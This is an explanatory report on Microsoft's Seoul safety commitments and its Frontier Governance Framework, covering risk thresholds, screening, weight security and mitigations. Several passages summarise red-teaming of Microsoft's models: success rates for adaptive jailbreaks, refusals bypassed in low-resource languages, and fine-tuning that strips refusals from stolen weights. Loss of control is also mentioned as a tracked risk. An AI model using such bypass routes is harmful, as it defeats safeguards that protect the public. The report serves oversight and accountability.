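# Microsoft's Seoul commitments on risk assessment and mitigations, and the Seoul Tracker's verdict

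## What Microsoft promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, made them to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, decide how much risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, by the next summit, in France.

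Seoul was the second such summit. At the first, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration on AI risk, and several developers agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from the opening day in Seoul, lists the sixteen signatories. Nine were American (Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and Minimax joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in the press release that safety frameworks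 must help address risks emerging at the frontier, and that the industry had to keep adapting its policies to the science.

No law enforced these commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that a spokesperson for the responsible British ministry, asked when it would push for mandatory rules, answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was some reason to ask, because Politico had reported a month earlier that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute access.

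Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force, though not the Seoul text itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite California's SB-53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It is still unclear what would count as a violation.

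### Which models the promises cover

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this standard is relative, a model at the frontier in May 2024 may be well behind it a year later. A company whose models trail the leaders may have no frontier model, and therefore nothing to assess under Commitment I.

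In Seoul, each firm's commitments covered "their frontier models or systems". This wording matters more for Microsoft than for most signatories. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for the Bletchley summit, says that the company "works closely with OpenAI" on frontier models, and that anyone wanting a full account of how the two firms developed and deployed those models should read both firms' answers together. The signatories never settled whether an OpenAI model inside a Microsoft product counts as one of Microsoft's. The words "or systems" suggest that the product at least counts, since a system is a model plus the software around it.

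### The commitments around I and III

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. Commitments I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. Three of them bear closely on Commitments I and III:

- **Commitment II:** companies will set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and will monitor whether a model has crossed them or is getting close.
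- **Commitment IV:** companies will set out what they intend to do when a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme will not develop or deploy it at all.
- **Commitment V:** companies will keep investing in their ability to do all this, which includes checking that their mitigations remain adequate.

The signatories left themselves room to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes in public.

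### Commitment I, clause by clause

Commitment I is a promise to assess risk. Only the first of its three sentences uses the word "will"; the other two describe what risk assessments "should" consider.

The sentence that uses "will" is about timing. Companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". The commitment to do so before deployment is unqualified, but assessment "before and during training" is required only "as appropriate". The life cycle continues after release, so on a natural reading, one round of tests just before launch would not be enough.

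Under the commitments, an assessment should consider the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do under test, and the context in which the company develops and deploys it, such as who can access the model and what tools are attached. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, regretted that the text did not address internal deployment, where a company uses its own model to build the next one. The word "developed" comes closest to covering that case, but it is a weak basis for a duty.

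Companies should also consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations". A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Considering efficacy means finding out how well the safeguards work, not just listing them. The risks are those of "foreseeable use and misuse", so a company has to consider honest customers who cause harm by accident as well as attackers.

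According to the last sentence, companies should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The text gives independent evaluators and home governments (for Microsoft, the US government) as examples of outside testers. Read strictly, this is weak because companies only have to consider results, not commission tests. A company that invites no outside testers has no outside results to consider.

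For Microsoft, then, the checklist is:

1. It assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it.
2. It assesses them before and during training, as appropriate, and goes on doing so after release.
3. It takes account of the model's capabilities and of the context of development and deployment.
4. It examines how well its mitigations work.
5. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use.
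6. It considers the results of internal and external evaluations, as appropriate.

### Commitment III, clause by clause

Commitment III is one sentence long. Companies will "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" so that risks stay "within defined thresholds".

To explain how it identifies mitigations, a company has to describe how it chooses a measure to fit a risk it has found. Explaining how it implements them is a separate task, which requires describing how the measure gets into the model or product, and ideally who is responsible and at what stage. A list of safeguards alone does neither very well, since it leaves out why the company chose them and when it applies them.

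The signatories gave two examples of what the explanation should include. The safety example is "modifying system behaviours", which would cover training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The security example is "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without the filters the company placed around it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which AI companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing weights.

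The phrase "defined thresholds" ties Commitment III to Commitment II. Under Commitment III, a mitigation is meant to keep a risk below a threshold the company has already set. If that threshold is vague, nobody can tell whether the mitigation is strong enough, however well the company describes it. The signatories seem to have seen this problem, because they added in a note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

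The checklist for Commitment III is shorter:

1. Microsoft explains how it identifies mitigations.
2. It explains how it implements them.
3. The explanation covers changes to the behaviour of the system.
4. It covers security for unreleased weights.
5. It connects the mitigations to defined thresholds.

### Assessing and articulating

The two commitments call for different evidence because they use different verbs. Commitment I is to assess, which a company does to a particular model at a particular time. A company can describe the procedure in a framework, but the description does not show that anyone followed it. To check Commitment I, an outsider would need to know which tests Microsoft ran on which model, when, with what results, and whether anyone outside the company took part.

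Commitment III requires Microsoft to articulate its approach to mitigations, so Microsoft could keep it by publishing a sufficiently clear document, even before applying any mitigations. A company with excellent safeguards would still break the commitment if it published no account of them.

Commitment I is a promise to assess models, and a framework written before any model has been assessed under it can demonstrate a method at most. The preamble could be read to mean that the companies agreed to supply no other proof, for Commitment I or the rest, because they undertook there to act responsibly and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". But in Commitment VII they also promised public transparency about how they implement Commitments I to VI, except for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to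 the public benefit. Outsiders therefore have some claim to evidence beyond the framework, though the exceptions are wide.

Stelling and colleagues faced the same problem when they scored twelve companies' frameworks. A company may do more or less than it writes down, and outsiders can't tell which without independent audits.

A weak reading of "articulate" would make Commitment III almost trivial to meet, since any document with a section on mitigations would pass. In the 2024 forum commentary, the author considered the placing of thresholds and the sufficiency of mitigations "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate, and worried that a company could publish a basically meaningless policy without people noticing. It seems fairer to require an explanation detailed enough for a reader to predict roughly what the company would do. Even then, Commitment III only requires companies to explain.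 The duty to act on the explanation comes chiefly from Commitment IV and from a line of the preamble where the companies affirmed that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights.

### How "as appropriate" loosens the test

"As appropriate" appears twice in Commitment I and never in Commitment III. The signatories did not say who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides. If Microsoft skipped a risk assessment during training, it could say that none was appropriate for that model, and outsiders could not cite anything in the text to contradict it. Stelling and colleagues found the same phrase, along with "may consider", throughout the companies' own frameworks. They scored such wording lower than firm promises because it limits what outsiders can verify.

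A dispute over Google, another signatory, shows the effect. Google publicly released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report on 16 April that did not mention outside testers, and twelve days later added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. The campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter of protest, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which 63 British parliamentarians signed. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

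PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sets out the accusations behind the letter, is more careful than its title. It accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of Commitment I, but of "explicitly" violating Commitment VIII, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google said that it had tested the model internally before release, and Commitment I requires outside results only as appropriate, so even a critic could not show a clear breach. Commitment VIII is a promise to explain, and Google had not explained the role of governments even when reporters asked.

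The same asymmetry applies to Microsoft. Anyone who read its framework would see a gap in its explanation of mitigations, but a gap in its risk assessments could go unnoticed because of a qualifier or a lack of published results.

### Microsoft's answer

The frameworks were due by the French summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had still not published theirs by that November. Microsoft met the deadline, and the change log in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) dates the first version to 8 February. On the opening page, the company wrote that the framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Microsoft kept that sentence in its revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in which it also refers to laws in the European Union, California and New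 York to determine which models it screens.

In its public Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded Microsoft and the other fifteen original signatories on how they had followed through on their commitments.

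## How Microsoft's framework assesses risk

Microsoft assesses models in two stages. The first, the leading indicator assessment, uses general benchmarks to find models that need a closer look. Those models then get a deeper capability assessment, in which Microsoft tests for particular dangerous abilities and gives each one a risk level. The company can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation first.

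### Three dangerous abilities

In version 1, from February 2025, Microsoft tracked three capabilities, chosen because it thought they could emerge in the short to medium term. Two concern misuse. A model might give "significant capability uplift" to someone who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or to someone planning a highly destructive cyberattack. Uplift is the extra help a model gives beyond what the person could already do with existing tools and information. The third capability, advanced autonomy, is the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. A separate governance programme for all of Microsoft's AI covers risks that depend mostly on where and how people use a model.

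Each capability has four risk levels, shortened here:

| Risk level | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software jobs of under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person plan phishing and similar attacks, but not execute them | Completes software tasks of a few hours, but needs people to correct complex errors |
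| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person on a known one | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful uplift in highly disruptive attacks | Completes a range of tasks worth multiple days of labour and corrects complex errors, or does most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift on a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

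Microsoft kept the thresholds qualitative because it wanted flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment was still at an early stage. That is reasonable, but two careful testers could look at the same trial and disagree about the risk level. For example, "some assistance" to an expert working on a known weapon is medium risk, but Microsoft did not specify how much more help would raise the rating.

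### The screening

Microsoft's leading indicator assessment measures six general abilities that the company regards as precursors to dangerous ones: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. It does not test for weapons or hacking abilities. Microsoft considers the six precursors the most useful early warning available, and intends to move towards testing the dangerous abilities directly as evaluations mature.

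A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. It must also measure an advanced ability rather than a narrow application, and have enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers. The 70% rule makes sense, since a test on which the leading models already score near the maximum can't show a large improvement. But the rule also requires Microsoft to keep replacing its tests, and because Microsoft did not name the tests, outsiders cannot compare one year's screening with the next.

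Version 1 required screening for any model that Microsoft's teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", or that the company otherwise expected to have them. It also covered any model whose pre-training, the long first phase of learning from data, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few of Microsoft's own models since then seem likely to have reached that threshold. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, describes a reasoning model with 35 billion parameters active at a time. It was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the threshold.

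Its much larger successor, MAI-Base-2, has 80 billion active parameters, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By the same estimate, Microsoft would have had to train it on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. So in practice, screening would have depended on the company's own view of what its teams were aiming for.

Microsoft's screening schedule is stricter than anything Commitment I requires. Microsoft screens models during pre-training, after pre-training, and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and new tools can make a finished model more capable.

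### The deeper assessment

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening moves on to the deeper assessment. Testers check whether it has a tracked capability at a high or critical level, partly by attacking the model as an adversary would. They record their methods, their results and any doubts about the tests' validity. Outside experts take part "as appropriate", a qualifier that also loosens Commitment I.

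Testers also have to try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, because a model could look harmless only because they hadn't tried hard enough. They may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or run several copies together. They are supposed to allow for the resources a realistic attacker would have.

The last part is a "holistic risk assessment", which weighs the test results against factors outside the model, including how much the model adds to existing tools and to models that anyone can download. Microsoft then assigns a "pre-mitigation" level for each tracked capability. But the holistic assessment also considers "potential system-level mitigations", so a safeguard that Microsoft only plans to add could lower a level that is supposed to describe the model without safeguards.

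### A model that only matches its rivals

In a footnote to version 1, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a "significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. On the plain meaning of the footnote, a Microsoft model that could help a novice make a known pathogen would not get a deeper assessment if a rival's model could already do so equally well, because the new model would not be beyond the frontier.

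Comparing models with existing tools at the screening stage can be defended, since another source of dangerous help adds little risk if that help is already on sale elsewhere. But a second, less guarded source matters a good deal if the rival offers its model only behind strong safeguards or to vetted customers. Microsoft also makes this comparison in the deeper assessment, where it has test results to use. At the screening stage, it has to assume the answer because no one has yet tested the model for weapons or hacking capabilities.

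The definition is also narrower than the one in Seoul, where the companies promised to assess models that "match or exceed" the most advanced. Microsoft would still screen a model that only matches them, and that could count as a risk assessment, though a limited one.

Microsoft's models are close to this line. 凤凰网 reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff in October 2026 that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In November, after publishing a score on a text-prediction test that OpenAI had proposed as a common yardstick, Suleyman put MAI-Base-2 only "in the same ballpark", according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a coding model that month and put its quality at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Under the footnote, a model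 at 98% of a rival's level would not count as frontier on that ability.

The same announcement included MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hacking is a tracked capability but is not among the six general abilities used in the screening, so a small specialist model could be the best in the world at hacking without standing out there.

### When autonomy becomes high risk

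The autonomy thresholds are the only ones with units of time, so they should be the easiest to apply. Microsoft rates a few hours of work as medium and "multiple days" as high. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete tasks that would take a skilled human up to 27 hours, largely in software, about half the time.

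Microsoft did not specify whether it meant working days or 24-hour days, or where a task of one working day would fall. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days but only slightly more than one 24-hour day. Microsoft also set no success rate. These models seem to reach the high level if succeeding at a task half the time is enough, but they may fall well short if they have to succeed nine times in ten. The high level also calls for "generalist" tasks and for a model that corrects complex errors itself, and a time horizon measured mostly on software doesn't show whether a model meets either requirement.

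A model also rates high if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On that evidence, high seems the better rating for the best public models, though Microsoft could still defend medium from the framework's text. METR's result is not a rating of any Microsoft model, but Microsoft claims to be within 2% of a leading OpenAI model on coding, so the same question arises for its own models.

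### Whose models count

In version 1, Microsoft referred to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" without specifying whether these included the OpenAI models that it sells through its Azure cloud service and uses in its Copilot assistant. The phrase about what "teams at Microsoft" are optimising suggests that the OpenAI models were excluded, although the catch-all for any model expected to have frontier capabilities could include them.

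In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning models it builds itself. It screens a fine-tuned model from another company only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. An OpenAI model that Microsoft puts into Copilot with light changes therefore seems to fall outside the framework.

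OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments too, and there is little point in two companies running the same biology tests on the same model. But Commitment I also covers the context of deployment, and Microsoft decides which tools and data a model in Copilot can access and which customers can use it.

In its 2023 response for the Bletchley summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before their release or deployment. Neither version of the framework mentions the board, so a reader cannot tell whether it still meets or what it decides. The framework therefore does not specify who assesses the risk of the models that most of Microsoft's customers have probably used.

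### What changed in 2026

The most useful addition is risk modelling. Microsoft now works with outside experts to develop specific scenarios for each tracked capability. Each scenario identifies the attacker, the technical step that holds them back, and how likely and severe the result would be. If a model can't get past that step, testers can rule out the scenario early. The remaining scenarios guide the deeper assessment. This links the general benchmarks to actual harm more clearly than version 1 did.

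Microsoft also added two tracked capabilities, loss of control (a model undermining people's ability to direct it or shut it down) and harmful manipulation of beliefs or behaviour at scale. Neither has risk levels yet. The company wrote that it was still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

Microsoft has removed the 10^26 trigger from its framework. European and American laws now determine which models it screens, which gives outsiders something firmer to check than the intentions of its teams. Microsoft has also removed the footnote defining frontier capabilities, leaving the term undefined, although models that show these capabilities still get a deeper assessment. Microsoft could use the term as it was used in the Seoul commitments, to include models that match the leading ones, but the text doesn't require this.

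Microsoft added a screening after post-training, the phase in which developers shape a model's behaviour. But it now repeats the deeper assessment only after "material changes" to a deployed model's risk profile, rather than every six months. Attackers' techniques can improve while a model stays the same, and the six-monthly assessments would have picked that up.

The text on outside testers is somewhat firmer. Microsoft now says it uses qualified third parties, and that experts independent of the development team decide on the third parties' involvement. In some cases the third party only reviews tests Microsoft has run itself.

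### What Microsoft has published about its own models

Since version 1 of the framework, Microsoft has promised to publish each model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, minus dangerous or commercially sensitive details, so outsiders can partly check its practice.

MAI-Thinking-1, released in preview in June 2026, is an example of a model that only matches its rivals. Microsoft AI wrote that it "does not lead the field" and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". Neither the report nor Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives a risk level for any tracked capability, and the model card refers readers to the report for safety information. Microsoft's catalogue page, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that the company did not evaluate the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted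 content without oversight.

Microsoft may still have kept to its framework, because MAI-Thinking-1 may have been out of scope. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Pre-training MAI-Thinking-1 took roughly 7 × 10^24, and Microsoft has not published how much its later training added. MAI-Base-2 is probably in scope, since it would pass 10^25 after about 21 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor was trained on.

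The team also did other safety testing on MAI-Thinking-1. In fifteen rounds during development, testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in which they tried to get the model to break its rules over five to ten turns of conversation. The team also tried about 9,500 prompts designed to get round its refusals. Simple tricks worked 4.4% of the time, combinations of tricks 17.6%, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers 26.8%, which is close to the results for two Claude models.

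These tests measure how often attacks on the model succeed, but not how much harm the model could help someone do after a successful attack. An uplift test would measure that, and its absence matters more because more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

The record is better for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing software flaws. According to the *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), Microsoft's AI Red Team benchmarked it on "leading indicators" of cyber capability, such as generating malware and developing complete exploits. Automated attacks drew on more than a million conversations, security experts tried to bring out the model's abilities by hand, and an independent third party found no critical-severity problems. Microsoft published scores, including zero on all three parts of an exploit-writing test.

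This looks much like the deeper assessment for one tracked capability, done on a model so small that the legal size thresholds would hardly cover it. Yet the card gives no risk level and does not mention the framework. The zero scores suggest a low or medium risk level for the model alone. But adding the model to the multi-model scanning system it was built for raised the system's score on a test of analysing real vulnerabilities from 88.4% to 95.95%, and Microsoft published no risk level for that system either.

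Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, restates the three original capabilities and the rule on low and medium risk. It also adds detail about the method, which was already the better-documented part.

### Testing by governments

On 5 May 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that officials can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing a model without safeguards helps show what it could do if they failed, which the refusal tests on MAI-Thinking-1 could not show.

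Microsoft made a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents both agreements as a way to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. The company also plans to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with the American scientists, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

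The agreements came two years after Seoul, and they make testing possible but do not themselves provide results. A month later, Microsoft AI described independent red-teaming of MAI-Thinking-1 and named its parent company's AI Red Team and outside vendors, but no government institute.

### Against the Commitment I checklist

1. **Assessment before deployment.** The framework requires it for every model in scope. Microsoft tested both MAI models before release, but for MAI-Thinking-1 it left out the dangerous capabilities that the framework is about.
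2. **Assessment during training and after release.** On paper Microsoft goes further than it promised, despite the looser schedule of 2026. The red-teaming of MAI-Thinking-1 began early in its development. Neither model has been out long enough for a six-monthly repeat to show a pattern.
3. **Capabilities and context.** The holistic assessment covers both. The weak spot is OpenAI models in Microsoft products, where Microsoft controls much of the context and the framework doesn't apply.
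4. **How well mitigations work.** Microsoft has published good evidence here. It reported a fall of roughly 22% in successful attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 across its priority categories after mitigation, along with the attacks that still worked.
5. **Misuse and ordinary use.** The framework is strongest on deliberate misuse. Most accidents by honest users belong to the general governance programme, and loss of control has no risk levels yet.
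6. **Internal and external results.** Microsoft used both. Independent red-teaming found that MAI-Thinking-1 would give answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Khmer and other languages that it reliably refused in English, and the team retrained it to close much of the gap.

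## How Microsoft's framework keeps risk within limits

After testers have rated a model's risks, Microsoft applies security measures to stop people from stealing the weights and safety measures to limit the harm that people can do with the finished product. Under version 1 of the framework, Microsoft can release a model rated high or critical only after these measures have lowered its risk to low or medium and senior executives have approved the release.

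### Security against theft

Microsoft called security the framework's first priority. Every model it screens gets "robust baseline security protection", which the company described only by listing outside standards.

A model rated high needs protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Microsoft gave three examples of such protection. It limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core researchers and the safety and security teams. It encrypts the weights and puts several layers of controls around them, in case one fails. It also has a red team try to steal the weights, with outside firms taking part "where appropriate".

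Microsoft promised its strongest security for critical models, but admitted that the necessary practices still need work. Its requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations that keep fuller logs, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Because model weights are very large files, a thief copying them over a slow enough connection would take so long that someone would probably notice.

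Microsoft bases a model's security level on its rating before mitigations, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps the stronger security even after its rating falls. This is the right choice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies, explains that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer holds the weights securely.

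### Safety measures in the product

Microsoft's main safety measure is training the model to refuse to give users harmful information related to a tracked capability. It also writes guidance for customers that covers the model's limits and prohibited uses and summarizes the test results. After release, it monitors for abuse and takes reports of problems from staff, customers and outsiders. It may release models with new or advanced abilities to a small group of trusted users first.

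Of these measures, guidance helps an honest customer but would hardly slow down someone building a weapon. Refusal and control over who gets access matter much more, and Microsoft has used both for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its small cybersecurity model. According to Microsoft's model card, the company trained it to patch bugs but not to deploy malware, and supplies it only to customers of one security product whom it has reviewed and approved.

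Stelling and colleagues noticed that Microsoft ties its security measures, but not its safety measures, to risk levels. Microsoft would secure a critical-risk model more tightly than a high-risk one, but it doesn't say whether it would also monitor that model more closely or release it more slowly.

### A model rated high for biological weapons

Suppose Microsoft's testers find that a new model gives someone with an ordinary science degree meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Microsoft would rate the model's risk as high, so it couldn't release the model as it is.

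Microsoft first makes sure the model has the security that a high rating requires. Its safety staff then train the model to refuse questions about obtaining, growing and spreading the pathogen. They also set up monitoring for people who keep asking, and perhaps plan to offer the model only to known research laboratories at first.

Testers then evaluate the model again. If it refuses the dangerous questions or gives only public information, they can rate its risk low. If the answers it still gives would help an expert somewhat but give the science graduate no meaningful help, the rating is medium. If the graduate still gets meaningful help, the rating stays high and the safety staff have to try something else. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if nothing works.

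Once the rating is low or medium, staff send the results from before and after mitigation to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. A recommendation goes with them, and it has to make the case for three things:

1. Mitigation has brought the model down to low or medium risk.
2. The marginal benefits of the model outweigh any remaining risk.
3. The safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy release.

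The executives make the final decision, and they must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities and reduce its risks. This check is sensible because a team could get a low risk rating by not testing the model thoroughly.

### Who checks the result

Microsoft's own executives judge whether the mitigation is sufficient, and Version 1 gives outsiders no role in that decision. Outside experts may have helped test the model's abilities, and outside firms may have tried to steal the weights as a test, but only where Microsoft thought it appropriate. Version 1 doesn't specify who carries out the second evaluation, so the team that built the safeguards could also test them.

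Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously. Stelling and colleagues credited Microsoft for the audit, which most companies lacked, but could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. In the example, a procedural audit would confirm that the executives received a three-part case, but not that the model was safe.

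Like most companies Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Microsoft described no process for outsiders to verify its safeguards against misuse. Only OpenAI and G42 did, and both left it optional. Microsoft's 2026 agreements with the American and British government institutes cover safeguards, so an outside check is now possible, but neither version of the framework requires the executives to wait for one.

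### What the second rating measures

Refusal training changes how a model answers, but it doesn't reliably remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. Someone with the weights could fine-tune the model until it stopped refusing.

The second rating is hard to interpret because Microsoft did not specify whether testers fine-tune the model for the dangerous task again after mitigation, as they may in the first assessment. If they do, the fine-tuning may undo the refusals, and the model would get a high rating even if it behaved well in the product. If they don't, the rating measures what a customer can get from the product rather than what the model can do.

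Microsoft probably intended the latter, since its definition of low risk for weapons includes a model that "does not respond". That is reasonable for a model that people can use only through Microsoft's servers, but the lower rating holds only while the weights stay secure and customers can't fine-tune the model. In its 2026 revision, Microsoft lists the ability to fine-tune a deployed model as an example of a change that calls for a new deeper assessment.

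Theft is harder to deal with, because the security for models rated high is not designed to stop government hackers. Microsoft could reply that a state with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model whose main danger is helping science graduates. That reply seems fair for the model in the example. It works less well for a model rated high because it helps experts create a new threat, since a state's scientists would be the obvious users.

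The framework is hardest to apply to autonomy, where a model can rate high for its coding skill alone. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests would not lower that rating. Read literally, the framework would require Microsoft to make the model worse at coding before releasing it, which a company selling coding models is unlikely to do. Microsoft could instead limit the model's tools or require human supervision and count these limits towards a lower rating, but its list of safety measures includes neither. This gap matters sooner than the one on weapons because the best public models may already rate high on coding.

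### How much Microsoft left open

Microsoft presented nearly all of these measures as examples because it considered the science immature. It described refusal as "an area of active research" and expected better techniques to appear. It therefore committed to achieving a rating of low or medium but left the methods open.

This is a good reason not to fix a list of techniques, but a weaker reason not to specify how strong the safeguards must be. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable standard for safeguard strength, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. xAI came closest. According to METR, it will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The limit is crude, since an attacker can ask repeatedly, but an outsider with the questions could check it. OpenAI promised to set an efficacy threshold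 for each safeguard.

Microsoft has the data to do something similar, since it measured how often attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 succeeded. But the framework doesn't specify how low that rate must be to bring a model from high to medium risk.

High and critical models also face the same deployment requirement, "further review and mitigations required". Microsoft could argue that only the remaining risk matters, so a model whose risk has been reduced to low is safe to release whatever its first rating. But this depends on the second rating being correct, and a mistake would do more damage with a critical model than with a high one.

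Microsoft itself has doubts about such tests. It wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD, that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings". If so, the immaturity of the science is a reason for a wider margin of safety on critical models, as well as for flexibility. Version 1 mentions a "safety buffer" in a heading, but the text below it does not set one.

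A deployment requirement may also come too late for critical autonomy, because a model that can fully automate AI research could cause trouble inside the company before anyone decides to sell it. Microsoft screens models during training, so it can pause earlier, "as appropriate". OpenAI's policy is firmer because it requires safeguards for critical models during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

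Although the framework weighs benefits against remaining risk, large benefits can't excuse a high rating, because the recommendation has to make all three parts of the case. Microsoft did not provide a method for the weighing. It said that the field urgently needs better ways to assess risk as a whole, and nobody has an accepted formula. Still, the benefits go largely to Microsoft and its customers while the public bears much of the risk, and the company did not promise to publish the executives' reasons.

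### How other developers specify security

The table compares Microsoft's security levels with those of five other developers, based mostly on the policies that METR had collected as of December 2025. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels mean protection against more capable attackers.

| Developer | Security for dangerous models | Security for the most dangerous models |
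|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Keeps out most cybercrime groups and insiders | "Highest level", with only likely measures named |
| Anthropic | Keeps out most attackers, including organised crime, employees and untargeted state programmes | Not yet defined |
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 for weapons and hacking | RAND level 3 or 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| G42 | Makes theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups | Resists concerted attempts with state support |
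| OpenAI | A list of required practices, with no set standard for sufficiency | Halts development until it has specified adequate controls |
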